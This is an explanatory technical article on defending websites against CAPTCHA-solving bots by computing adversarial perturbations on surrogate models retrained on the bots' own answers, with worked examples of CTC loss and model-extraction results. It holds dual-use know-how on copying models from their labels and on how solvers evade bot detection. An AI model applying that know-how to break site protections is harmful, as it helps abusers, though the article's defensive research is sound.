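# Attacking CAPTCHA solvers with surrogate models trained on their own answers

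## Who is attacking whom, and what can they see?

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a short test that websites use to keep out automated programs. It should be easy for people and hard for machines, but many programs now pass it. A website can respond by attacking those programs with computed changes to each test, which are meant to keep it readable for people but make the programs get it wrong.

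Suppose a site shows a visitor a distorted picture of the characters 7KQM and asks for the string. The visitor is a bot, which passes the picture to a recognition model and submits the model's answer, 7KOM. The site drew the picture, so it knows the answer is wrong and refuses entry. It has never seen the bot's model, but it now knows that the model misread the Q in this picture as an O. With enough such answers, the site can train its own model to make the same mistakes. It can inspect that model in full and use it to work out which changes to the next picture will cause more of them.

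The *site* is the party that issues the tests, and each test is a *challenge*. A *solver* is a program that answers challenges, and the *solver operator* is whoever runs it. A *surrogate* is the site's imitation of the solver (some papers call it a "substitute" or "proxy").

### CAPTCHAs, solvers and adversarial examples

The first CAPTCHA dates from 1997, when the search engine AltaVista wanted to stop bots from adding spam links to its database (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation*). CAPTCHAs come in image, audio, drag-and-drop and video versions, but the best-known form is still the text challenge, where the visitor types the characters in a picture.

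For years designers defended text challenges by bending and overlapping the characters. But an operator can collect challenges, label them with the right answers and train a neural network that copes with distortion at which people give up. In a 2014 experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, Google tested its most distorted text on people and on a model. People got 33% right and the model got 99.8%. Past that point, more distortion mostly locks out customers. For many challenge types an operator no longer has to train anything. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven off-the-shelf multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 18 real task types and warn that such models make solving cheap.

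An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture of a stop sign that looks ordinary to a person but that a neural network classifies as a yield sign. For a classifier F and an input x with correct label y, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x by some measure of distance and F(x′) ≠ y. The difference between x′ and x is the *perturbation*. The attacker usually computes it from the model's *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel, how fast and in which direction the model's error would change if that pixel became a little brighter.

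Perturbations are attractive for CAPTCHAs because they hinder programs more than people. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of perturbations, reports that neural networks rely on faint statistical features of an image that human perception discards, and that a decade of new architectures has not removed that dependence. The technique cannot stop operators who forward challenges to paid workers, because those workers can read anything that ordinary visitors can.

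### The model belongs to the abuser

When adversarial examples are used against CAPTCHA solvers, the defender computes the perturbations, and the model belongs to the party abusing the service. In most research on adversarial examples these roles are reversed. An attacker feeds altered inputs to a company's model, such as a traffic-sign reader or a spam filter, and the company tries to make the model sturdier. Xu and colleagues describe the same difference, and Zhang and colleagues call the two parties "protector" and "adversary" to keep them distinct. The CAPTCHA literature adds to the confusion by calling solvers "attacks". *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), for example, lists nine CAPTCHA attacks, meaning nine solvers.

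A site attacking a solver can use more visible perturbations than an attacker who needs a doctored stop sign to go unnoticed, because the site's visitors already expect an ugly picture and nobody is checking it for tampering. Shi and colleagues therefore require only that people can tolerate the perturbation. Xu and colleagues explain that a larger perturbation is harder for the solver operator to remove, and that a looser limit makes a working one easier to find. The site also doesn't need a particular wrong answer, so if the correct answer is 7KQM, any other string will do. Researchers call this an *untargeted* attack, and it is easier than a *targeted* one, which has to force one particular error.

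In another respect the site has the harder job. A bot that fails a challenge can try again, so even a low solve rate (the share of challenges that the solver answers correctly) lets many bots in. Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, found proposed ceilings on the solve rate between 0.6% and about 5% and set their own at 1.5%, which means that the perturbation has to work at least 98.5% of the time. They also want a method fast enough to produce possibly millions of challenges per second. Text challenges make the ceiling easier to meet, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. On a four-character challenge, a solver that still read each character correctly 35% of the time would succeed only about 1.5% of the time if its errors were independent.

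Then there is the order of play. Zhang and colleagues write the protector's problem as two conditions on the altered image T(x):

- d(x, T(x)) ≤ ε, so that the image remains useful to people
- F(g(T(x))) ≠ y, so that the unwanted program fails

Here d measures how much the image has changed, ε is the largest change allowed, and g is any processing the solver operator applies to the image before running its model F, such as blurring, compression, or a filter that strips perturbations. The site has to choose T before it knows g, and it cannot revise a challenge once it is on the visitor's screen. For a photograph posted online, the choice is permanent, so a filter invented next year will still work on it. But a CAPTCHA site issues a new challenge to the next visitor, so it can change its perturbations over time if it has some way to find out that the old ones have stopped working.

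### What the site can see

To compute a perturbation directly, the site would need the solver's gradient, which requires access to the solver's structure and parameters. This access is called *white-box*. A site might have it for a downloadable open-source solver, but not for one that an operator trained and runs in private. Any lesser access is called *black-box*, a term that covers very different situations.

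The site normally sees only the string that the solver types, because the solver has no reason to submit confidence scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) call this the label-only setting in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Scores would show the probability the model gave each reading, such as 51% for O and 48% for Q. A slight change to the picture would slightly change the scores, so the site could tell that an alteration was helping before the answer changed. Papernot and colleagues point out that labels reveal less than probabilities about what a model has learned. A string is still more informative than a pass or fail, because an answer like 7KOM shows the site which character was misread and what the solver took it for.

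Before any solver has appeared, or while the site cannot tell bots' answers from people's, the site has no information from a solver. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call this the *no-box* setting, where the attacker has labelled images of the right kind but nothing from the target.

For a site, black-box success is the demanding standard, as Zhang and colleagues observe. If a perturbation defeats a solver whose parameters the site already holds, that is little evidence that it will defeat the solvers that actually visit. In most security papers, the white-box result is the severe test because it reveals the worst that could happen to a model.

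### Three ways to attack a solver that the site cannot inspect

The simplest approach is for the site to attack a model of its own. It trains a recogniser on its own challenges, whose answers it already knows, computes perturbations on that recogniser and uses them in the challenges it sends out. This works to a degree because of *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to fool another. Shi and colleagues note that the two models can differ in architecture and training data, as long as both do the same task. Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, the dividing lines between inputs that a model puts in different classes, and they observed that the gradients of their imitation models correlated with those of the targets. A site can use this method from the first day, but if the operator's solver processes images differently from the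 site's recogniser, or filters them first, the perturbations fail, and the method gives the site no way to find out.

*Gradient estimation* does without an imitation model. One sends the target two copies of an image, with a single pixel slightly brighter in one and slightly darker in the other, and compares the scores. The difference gives the slope for that pixel, and repeating this for every pixel gives the gradient. Chen and colleagues work out the bill for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels: 268,203 values at two evaluations each, or 536,406 evaluations for one gradient, when an attack can take hundreds of gradient steps. Their own method, ZOO, updates small batches of values at a time. Ilyas and colleagues save more by nudging all the pixels at once in random directions. Their tests on an ImageNet classifier, a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, show how the cost climbs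 as the target returns less:

| What the target returns per query | Median queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

The jump in the last row comes from the workaround for missing scores. Most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, so comparing two labels usually reveals nothing. Ilyas and colleagues instead add random noise to the image many times, check how consistently the classifier still returns the label they want, and use the result as a substitute score. These are 2018 figures for targeted attacks, and a site that only needs the answer to be wrong would probably need fewer queries.

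Gradient estimation would still suit a CAPTCHA site poorly, and not only because of the number of queries. The method assumes that one can send the target any image at any time, but a site cannot query the solver on demand. It chooses the image, while the solver's operator decides when the bot appears and how many challenges it attempts. The site would have to use thousands of those attempts on near-copies of a single image, with no guarantee that the same solver was answering throughout, and some of the copies would go to people. The result would be a perturbation for one image that the site should not show again, since a basic requirement of Osadchy and colleagues' design is that challenges do not repeat.

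A surrogate trained on the target's responses gets around this, because an answer to any picture adds to one model, and that model then serves for every later picture. Papernot and colleagues worked out the procedure for ordinary classifiers:

1. Collect a small set of images of the right kind and ask the target to label each one.
2. Train a local network on the images and the labels.
3. Use the local network to make new images, shifting the old ones in directions where its output changes fastest, and ask the target to label those too.
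4. Retrain and repeat, then compute perturbations on the local network and send them to the target.

The attackers saw only the target's labels, not its scores. In their main test, the target was a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind, and it misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could each serve as a surrogate for every technique in the study except decision trees.

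A site cannot copy this procedure exactly. Papernot and colleagues could query their targets whenever they liked, but a site has to wait for bots, keep every challenge readable in case the visitor is a person, and work out which answers came from a solver. The site can, however, train on the answers that bots submit anyway.

A surrogate has the practical advantage that it can learn from the solver's answers, which are the only information a site receives, but it also has serious weaknesses. Chen and colleagues developed ZOO because perturbations lose some of their effect when transferred from a surrogate to the target, and they report that estimating the target's gradient directly does significantly better when the attacker can query it freely. Ilyas and colleagues add that transfer is least reliable for targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer. A site largely avoids that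 problem because any wrong answer will do. Even so, a target that misreads 84.24% of altered images still reads nearly 16% correctly, roughly ten times the maximum that Osadchy and colleagues set for a CAPTCHA.

### From Szegedy to feedback-trained surrogates

Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013 and noticed that they transfer between models. For the next few years, researchers mostly treated both findings as a threat. Papernot and colleagues then turned transfer into a working attack on models they could not inspect, in a paper first circulated in 2016 and published in 2017.

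Also in 2017, DeepCAPTCHA used the idea for defense. Osadchy and colleagues added noise to photographs of objects, computing it on a network they controlled and relying on it to transfer to the solvers' networks. Their main worry was that an attacker would remove the noise. On black-and-white images of digits, a standard perturbation could be removed by forcing every pixel back to black or white or by applying a common smoothing filter, so they designed noise to survive filtering. In 2019 Shi and colleagues built aCAPTCHA, which covers both text and images and includes eight new ways of generating perturbations and ten preprocessing steps that a solver operator might try. Their "text" was MNIST, a standard collection of single handwritten digits, which are quite different from a real four-character challenge. Both systems relied on transfer alone and did not use the answers of the solvers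 they were meant to stop.

advCAPTCHA added that step in 2020. Its designers retrained the surrogate on answers that solvers had submitted, and they tried the method on a live site. Such trials are rare: Zhang and colleagues tabulate sixteen adversarial CAPTCHA methods published between 2017 and 2026, advCAPTCHA not among them, and found no evidence of sustained operation for any of the sixteen.

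## How is the first surrogate built, before any answers arrive?

When a site starts to perturb its challenges, it has no answers from solvers to learn from, so advCAPTCHA's designers first trained an ordinary CAPTCHA solver of their own on challenges whose answers they knew. They rejected the option of waiting for bots and training a surrogate on the bots' answers alone, on the grounds that this does not work for deep networks. That claim is too strong, but a site still has good reasons to build its own solver first.

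### Why not learn from the solver's answers alone?

The target's labels alone can be enough to train a surrogate that works for an attack, even if the surrogate reads poorly. Papernot and colleagues started one of their surrogates from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and trained it on about 6,400 labels from the target. The surrogate read only 67% of test digits correctly, yet the target misread 78.72% of the images they used it to perturb.

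But Papernot and colleagues could choose every image they sent, which a CAPTCHA site cannot do. The choice mattered, because their surrogates failed to learn when they tried random noise. Their method was also designed for someone who cannot collect a large labelled training set, whereas a site that draws its own challenges can produce as many as it likes, each with its correct answer.

Learning from labels alone also takes many labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories, using only the labels they returned. A small network that started from random parameters agreed with its target on 50% of test images after 1,000 labels, 73% after 5,000 and 91% after 45,000. Two larger networks that had already been trained to classify other photographs agreed with the same target on 80% and 81% after 1,000 labels.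 Their earlier training probably explains most of the gap, though their greater capacity may explain some of it.

In the same experiments, after 45,000 labels, surrogates with the same architecture as their targets reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. A site can train its own solver on its labelled challenges to reproduce most of the correct answers, so it needs the bots' answers only to learn the mistakes. If the site's solver and the operator's solver each get 90% of challenges right, both must be right on at least 80% of them.

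Cryptographers have recently recovered the parameters of very small networks exactly, rather than imitating them, but a CAPTCHA site can't use their method on a solver. The method requires knowing the network's architecture and being able to submit any input, readable or not, and the site can do neither. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used labels to reconstruct trained networks with 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

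### From picture to string

advCAPTCHA's surrogate is a convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN), a design that Shi, Bai and Yao (2015), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition*, introduced for reading words in photographs. It processes a challenge in four steps:

1. The program converts the picture to grey-scale. Colour rarely distinguishes one character from another, so dropping it makes the input smaller at little cost.
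2. Four convolutional layers detect local patterns such as strokes and curves. Their output is a grid of features in the same left-to-right order as the picture. The program cuts the grid into columns, or *frames*, each of which describes one vertical strip of the challenge.
3. Two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers pass along the frames and carry information from one to the next. For every frame, the network then outputs a probability for each character and one for "blank", which means that no new character belongs there.
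4. A decoder turns these probabilities into a string. The simplest decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that 77-KK-Q-MM, with hyphens for blanks, becomes 7KQM.

The convolutional layers alone would process each strip with only its immediate surroundings, which is often too little context because a wide character such as M extends over several strips. Shi, Bai and Yao also give the example of "il", which is easier to read by comparing the heights of the two letters than by looking at each separately. An LSTM layer can keep such information in a memory cell, with learned gates that control what enters, leaves and gets erased. In the original CRNN, each of the two recurrent layers runs in both directions, so the context for a strip includes what lies to its right as well as its left. That network has seven convolutional layers, while advCAPTCHA's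 version has four.

Earlier text readers often segmented the image, locating each character, cutting it out and classifying it alone. This requires a strong character detector, and overlapping characters are hard to detect. Another approach gives every possible string its own class. Shi, Bai and Yao mention a system with about 90,000 classes, one for each English word, but a four-character challenge drawn from 36 letters and digits has 1.68 million possible answers. A CRNN avoids both problems. It reads text without separating the characters, needs no labels for their positions, and can return strings of different lengths. The site can later add a bot's answers to the training data unchanged, since they are also strings without character positions.

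advCAPTCHA's designers tried six architectures, which solved between 75.6% and 94.1% of ordinary, unperturbed challenges. Even the weakest was a competent reader: on a four-character challenge, a solve rate of 75.6% corresponds to reading about 93% of characters correctly, if errors are independent.

The evidence that more accurate surrogates produce better perturbations is mixed, so the most accurate of the six may not be the best choice. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that a surrogate with 60% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71%. They concluded that accuracy and transfer have no strong correlation and that the choice of architecture matters little. But in their digit experiments, the share of perturbed images that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogate architectures, and the most accurate surrogate's perturbations transferred best.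 Removing the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. A spread that large matters to a site that needs to stop nearly every bot, and advCAPTCHA's designers later compared architectures on a live site.

The site doesn't have to guess the operator's exact architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a surrogate's architecture should suit the data, whatever the target's is. With 1,000 labels, an 18-layer surrogate agreed with a 34-layer target more often (82.5%) than a 34-layer surrogate did (78.7%), though with 45,000 labels the larger surrogate agreed slightly more often. By that reasoning, a text reader such as a CRNN suits text challenges. In 2020, it was also reasonable to guess that operators were running one. That guess is less safe now because, as Zhang and colleagues note, vision–language models and agents that operate a screen are replacing conventional recognisers.

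### The CTC loss

To train the CRNN, the site needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a challenge. This is hard to calculate because the network outputs probabilities for perhaps 25 frames, while the correct answer has four characters and nobody has marked which frames belong to which character. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (CTC), by Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006), solved this problem for speech recognition, where sounds and letters have the same mismatch. *Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2018), a survey, describes how to apply CTC to images by treating each image as a sequence of vertical strips.

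A *path* assigns one symbol, either a character or a blank, to every frame. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that the network gives those symbols in their frames. Many paths collapse to the same string once the decoder merges repeats and deletes blanks. CTC defines the probability of a string l, given a picture x, as the sum over all of those paths, and the loss as minus its natural logarithm:

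- p(l | x) = Σ p(π | x), over every path π that collapses to l
- CTC loss = −ln p(l | x)

Take a picture with only two frames, whose correct answer is the single letter A. Suppose that the network gives A a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and puts the rest on the blank:

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | A |
| A | blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | A |
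| blank | A | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | A |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | (empty) |

The first three paths all give A, so P("A") = 0.8 and the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. A perfect answer would have a loss of zero. If training raised the probability of A in the first frame from 0.6 to 0.9, P("A") would rise to 0.95 and the loss would fall to 0.051.

A site that wants to cause an error tries to raise the loss. If a perturbation removes every trace of the A from the first frame in the example, the second frame still supplies the letter with probability 0.5, so the loss rises only to 0.693. To make the character unreadable to the model, the perturbation has to suppress it in every frame where it appears. The gradient of the CTC loss accounts for all the paths at once, so using it to raise the loss automatically targets all of these frames.

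The blank also lets the network write double letters. The decoder merges repeated characters unless a blank separates them, so a string like 7KKM needs a blank between its two Ks. Each doubled letter therefore needs an extra frame, and a string can never have more characters than the picture has frames. Neither limit matters much for CAPTCHAs, because they are short.

Adding up the paths one by one would be slow. According to Hannun's *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), a string of U characters with no immediate repeats has as many paths through a picture of T frames as there are ways to choose T − U items from T + U. That is three paths for the example above and about 4.3 million for four characters in 25 frames. The *forward-backward algorithm* of Graves and colleagues avoids listing them by merging partial paths that reach the same point in the string at the same frame, so a forward pass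 over the 25-frame challenge computes at most 225 values.

The loss depends on the probability of a string, but a bot submits whatever its decoder returns, which may not be the most probable string. Suppose the network gave A a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in both frames. The most probable path would be two blanks, at 0.36, so the simple decoder would return an empty string, even though the three paths that give A would add up to 0.64. Graves and colleagues report that the simple decoder works well in practice, and Hannun notes that it works best when one path has most of the probability. Still, a change in the loss doesn't always change the answer, and the answer can change while the correct string remains the most probable one.

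A challenge with one label, such as a single digit or a photograph of a bus, doesn't need CTC. The network outputs one set of probabilities for the whole image, and the usual loss is *cross-entropy*, −ln p(y | x), where y is the correct class. If the network gives "bus" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223, the same as in the CTC example. Cross-entropy takes the probability directly from one output, while CTC sums it over many paths, so the two losses are equal when there is one character and a single frame.

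Applying cross-entropy to every frame of a text challenge requires first deciding which symbol each frame should contain. In the two-frame example, if the labels were A in both frames, the loss would be −ln 0.30 = 1.204. If they were a blank and then an A, it would be −ln 0.20 = 1.609. The loss would be higher because the network placed the A slightly early, even though the decoder would return the right string. Graves and colleagues observed this with speech, where frame-by-frame training penalized a network for misplacing the boundary of a sound it had identified correctly.

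Given the picture, CTC treats the outputs in different frames as independent, so it is poor at learning which letters tend to follow one another. Hannun's example is a recording of "triple A", which can fairly be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". Once the model has output the first A, another A should become more likely, but CTC cannot represent that. This weakness is harmless for random strings like 7KQM, because the previous characters give no clue to the next one.

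### Which challenges should it train on?

advCAPTCHA's designers trained the surrogate on 12 challenge schemes, a *scheme* being one style of challenge with its own fonts, lengths and distortions. Seven of the schemes were real and five were synthetic. Since a site perturbs only its own challenges, training on other sites' schemes may look like wasted effort. The argument for it is that commercial solvers serve customers who want to get past many different sites, so their operators train them on many schemes, and a surrogate that has seen only one may read in a different way. If a scheme uses a single font, for instance, a surrogate could learn to recognise Q by the exact length of its tail. A solver that has met dozens of fonts would have to rely on something more general. Blurring the tail would then fool the surrogate and leave the solver unharmed.

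Some of Oliynyk and colleagues' results fit this argument, although they concern photographs. Targets were easier to imitate when their training history resembled the imitator's. A small network trained from scratch on 45,000 computer-generated images, labelled by the target, matched about 68% of the answers from two targets that had also started from scratch, but only 51% of the answers from a target that had first trained on ImageNet.

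The choice of images also mattered. With 45,000 labels, an 18-layer surrogate agreed with its targets on 92% to 95% of test images when trained on the targets' own training data. Agreement was 88% to 92% with a harder collection of photographs from the same domain, and 74% to 79% with the simpler generated images. The generated images differed from the real ones in more than difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety alone matters. It does suggest that a site that can't get the operator's training data should choose images that are too hard over ones that are too easy.

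Easy material also makes the surrogate look better than it is. After 1,000 labels, the surrogates trained on generated images correctly classified 93% to 96% of held-out generated images, but only 66% to 67% of the real test images. Similarly, a surrogate trained on one CAPTCHA scheme could score almost perfectly on new challenges from that scheme and still be a bad model of a solver with broader training.

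Synthetic schemes are an easy way to add variety, and they can also teach a network to read real text. Shi, Bai and Yao trained their CRNN only on eight million generated word images, and it worked well on photographs of real signs and words. People who build solvers also use synthetic data. In *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a solver on synthetic challenges, then refined it on a small number of real ones. A surrogate with synthetic schemes in its training data may therefore resemble an operator's solver in how it was trained as well as in its task.

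Whether the first surrogate should be trained on a variety of CAPTCHA schemes depends on who is sending the bots. An operator who cares about only one valuable site can collect that site's challenges and train a solver only on them. A surrogate trained on the site's own scheme might then match the solver more closely. Before the first answers arrive, the site cannot tell whether the operator is targeting it alone or many sites.

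## How do the solver's answers retrain the surrogate?

The site needs a surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the solver, but one trained only on correct answers makes its own. The site starts to receive examples of the solver's mistakes once it sends out perturbed challenges, because every bot that attempts one returns the string its solver read. *Text Captcha Is Dead* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020) describes advCAPTCHA, which collects the submitted answers, removes those that people probably typed, and trains the surrogate further on the rest.

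### Which answers came from bots?

advCAPTCHA's designers looked for bots with three kinds of signal that a site can record about any visitor: the environment (the browser and device, for instance), the frequency of requests and the movement of the mouse. Experts reviewed the results after about a week. Xu and colleagues describe similar checks in Google's reCAPTCHA. When a visitor ticks the "I'm not a robot" box in version 2, the system examines their cookies and search history, and it shows a picture challenge only if it is still unsure. Version 3 asks for no input at all and judges visitors by how they move the mouse and type.

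A site that can recognise bots this way still has reason to challenge them, because it has to admit or refuse each visitor within seconds and may lose a customer whenever it refuses a person by mistake. When the site collects training data, it can wait a week and throw out every doubtful answer, because it needs a clean sample of bots and not a full list. The surrogate therefore runs about a week behind the solver. If the operator replaces the solver in the meantime, the site will train the surrogate on the old solver's answers.

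Browser signals are also getting weaker. Many solvers control the browser through an automation framework such as Selenium, which sets a property that any site can check. The solver in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) avoids this by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard events through the operating system. It passed all 100 sessions on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page, using an ordinary Chrome browser and moving the mouse in straight lines. An earlier solver used for comparison needed changing network addresses, browser cookies and artificially curved mouse paths to do well. A demonstration page may be more lenient than a login page under attack, so mouse signals may still help detect bots, but a site that relies on them alone will probably mistake some bots for people.

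The length of an answer can also help distinguish bots from people. advCAPTCHA compared bots' and people's answers to challenges whose length its surrogate had misjudged. Of the bots' answers, 76% had the wrong number of characters, compared with 2% of the people's. A person who can't make out a letter usually still sees that there is one, and guesses. A CRNN doesn't count characters, so a perturbation that turns one letter's frames into blanks shortens its answer.

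The chance that an answer of the wrong length came from a bot depends on the share of all answers that come from bots. It is 97% if bots give half of the answers, but 67% if they give only 5%, in which case a third of the answers that the site labels as a solver's would be human. Two wrong lengths in a row from the same visitor would raise the 67% to almost 99%, if the two errors were independent.

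The 76% would not hold for challenges in general, because the designers chose ones that had already confused their surrogate. A solver that reads very differently from the surrogate might get the length right and pass as human, even though its answers would be the most useful for retraining. An operator who knows that a site always uses four characters can also make the solver return exactly four. If the site keeps only answers of the wrong length, it trains on the solver's failures and has no record of which perturbations the solver read correctly. It would do better to use the length test to identify which visitors are solvers, and then keep all of their answers.

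### Why perturbed challenges are better queries

A *query* here is a challenge whose answer the site uses for training. advCAPTCHA needed about a tenth as many queries with perturbed challenges as with ordinary ones.

Some arithmetic makes a factor of that size plausible. Suppose that the solver and the surrogate each read 90% of ordinary challenges correctly and share half of their mistakes. Their answers then differ on only 10% of ordinary challenges. Perturbed challenges are more informative because the site has already checked that they fool the surrogate. If the solver reads one correctly, the perturbation did not transfer. If the solver gets it wrong, the site sees whether it made the same mistake as the surrogate. Nearly every answer to a perturbed challenge is therefore of some use. The site also doesn't need extra challenges to collect these answers, since it would have shown the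 same ones to suspected bots anyway.

Surrogates are also worst at copying a solver's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this partly to randomness in training, which mainly affects what a model gets wrong. A site that trains its own solver, however carefully, can't expect to reproduce the target solver's chance mistakes without seeing examples of them.

Besides giving the same answers as the solver, the surrogate needs a gradient that points in roughly the same direction as the solver's, because the site uses the surrogate's gradient to compute perturbations. Salman and Bicakci tested this in a simulation with picture challenges, where the site knew the operator's starting model, training data and training procedure. When the site could also reproduce the order in which the solver processed its training images, the gradients had an alignment of 0.42 by the end, and the solver averaged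 28.4% accuracy against new perturbations. When the solver shuffled the same images differently, the alignment was only 0.07 and the solver averaged 52.9%. A site can therefore know nearly everything about how an operator trains and still end up with a poor surrogate. The simulated site never looked at the solver's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost alignment they would have restored.

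When two similar pictures get different labels, a decision boundary lies between them, so labels carry information about the boundary even though they don't directly give a gradient. Perturbed challenges are more likely than ordinary ones to lie close to a boundary, which is the usual argument for querying a target with them.

Evidence for this argument outside CAPTCHAs is mixed. Oliynyk and colleagues added perturbed images to the queries for their photograph classifiers, in 15 combinations of target and number of labels. Agreement with the target rose in six and fell in nine, with changes between −3.8 and +3.0 percentage points. However, they measured agreement on ordinary photographs, while a CAPTCHA site needs agreement on perturbed pictures. Their perturbations were also tiny, and they suspect larger ones would have transferred better.

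*Active learning* did better in the same experiments. The surrogate ranks a pool of candidate images by how useful their labels would be, and the target labels only the top-ranked ones. With 10,000 labels this raised agreement by 3.3 to 5.2 points, but with 1,000 or 5,000 it sometimes lowered it, probably because a surrogate trained on so few labels ranks images badly. A CAPTCHA site could use this method by drawing a thousand challenges, ranking them, and keeping the best ones ready, since it can't control when a bot will arrive.

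### The retraining loss

*Model extraction* is the general name for copying a model from its responses. It ordinarily minimises a single term, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) gives as the average of L(F(X), Y), where F is the copy, X is an input and Y is what the target returned for it. advCAPTCHA's designers add another term:

L(θ, x_q, y_q) + λ · L(θ, x_o, y_o)

- θ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and L is the CTC loss, minus the log probability that the surrogate gives to a string.
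- x_q is a challenge that the solver has attempted, and y_q is the solver's answer, right or wrong.
- x_o is a challenge from the surrogate's original training set, and y_o is its correct answer.
- λ sets how much the original challenges count.

If a perturbed challenge reads 2DUA and the solver answers 2DUS, the site trains the surrogate to output 2DUS, even though the site has the correct answer. Training on 2DUA instead would teach the surrogate to read the text correctly despite the perturbation, so it would imitate this solver less closely.

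Suppose that the surrogate gives 2DUS a probability of 0.1, so that the solver's answer contributes −ln 0.1 = 2.303 to the loss. On a typical original challenge it gives the correct string a probability of 0.9, which contributes 0.105 with λ = 1 and 1.054 with λ = 10. Now imagine a change to the parameters that would raise the probability of 2DUS to 0.5 but disturb the surrogate's ordinary reading, so that the 0.9 fell to 0.7:

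| λ | Loss before the change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2.408 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 3.356 | 4.260 |

With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the change lowers the loss, so training favours it. With λ = 10, the damage to ordinary reading outweighs the better imitation, so the surrogate either fits the solver's answer some other way or mostly fails to learn it.

The solver's right answers matter as much as its wrong ones. If the solver had correctly answered 2DUA, the surrogate would probably have given that string a low probability, because the perturbation had fooled it. The loss would then be large, and retraining would teach the surrogate to resist the perturbation, as the solver did. The site's next perturbation would have to work in some other way.

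advCAPTCHA's designers tested three fixed values of λ on a training set that contained no human answers. The solver's solve rate on the resulting challenges was 40.3% with λ = 0, 25.5% with λ = 1 and 41.3% with λ = 10. The two extremes probably failed for opposite reasons. Without the original challenges, a surrogate can fit a small batch of answers by forgetting how to read, a problem that researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, and its gradient then has little to do with any competent solver's. With a weight of 10, the surrogate hardly moves from where it started. The results don't establish that 1 is the best value, since the designers tried nothing between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 10. And even 25.5% is 17 times the ceiling of 1.5% that Osadchy and colleagues set for a CAPTCHA.

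A fixed λ is also hard to choose, because the best value may depend on how many answers the site has collected and how far they are from what the surrogate already does, and both change from week to week. The designers therefore use a rule that adjusts λ during training to keep the surrogate's accuracy on the original challenges near 90%. If accuracy falls below that, the original challenges need more weight, and if it stays above, the solver's answers can have more. The site can measure this accuracy, but choosing the target still takes judgement, because 90% accuracy is only a proxy for the site's actual goal of a low solve rate for the real solver.

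Another common remedy for forgetting is to change the mix of training data instead of the loss. Salman and Bicakci do this with *experience replay*, which they apply to a solver. When they teach a picture classifier a new category from a handful of images, they add one old image from each of the 13 categories it already knows for every new image. Some forgetting remained. After the classifier learned taxis from five images, its accuracy on the old categories fell by 6.8 percentage points from the original 83.1%, and after it learned boats, it fell by 17.2 points. They explain that taxis look much alike, while a yacht has little in common with a rowing boat, so the model has to change more to put them in one category. A surrogate may face a similar problem if several different solvers visit the site and their answers contradict one another.

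### What if some of the answers are human?

The 25.5% above is for the favourable case where the site has separated bots from people perfectly. No filter removes every human answer, so the advCAPTCHA paper also tests retraining with human answers mixed in.

Human answers in the training data bias the surrogate in one direction, which does more harm than random noise would. Most people read a perturbed challenge correctly, so their answers look like those of a solver that the perturbation failed to fool. The surrogate then learns to resist perturbations that do fool the real solver, and the site stops using them.

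The contamination is also worse among the correct answers, which the site relies on to find out where its perturbations fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are human, and the solver reads 40% of the challenges correctly while people read 90%. The set then contains 360 correct answers from bots and 90 from people, so people contribute 10% of all the answers but 20% of the correct ones. Their share of the correct answers grows as the perturbations work better. If the solver read only 10% correctly, half of the correct answers would come from people.

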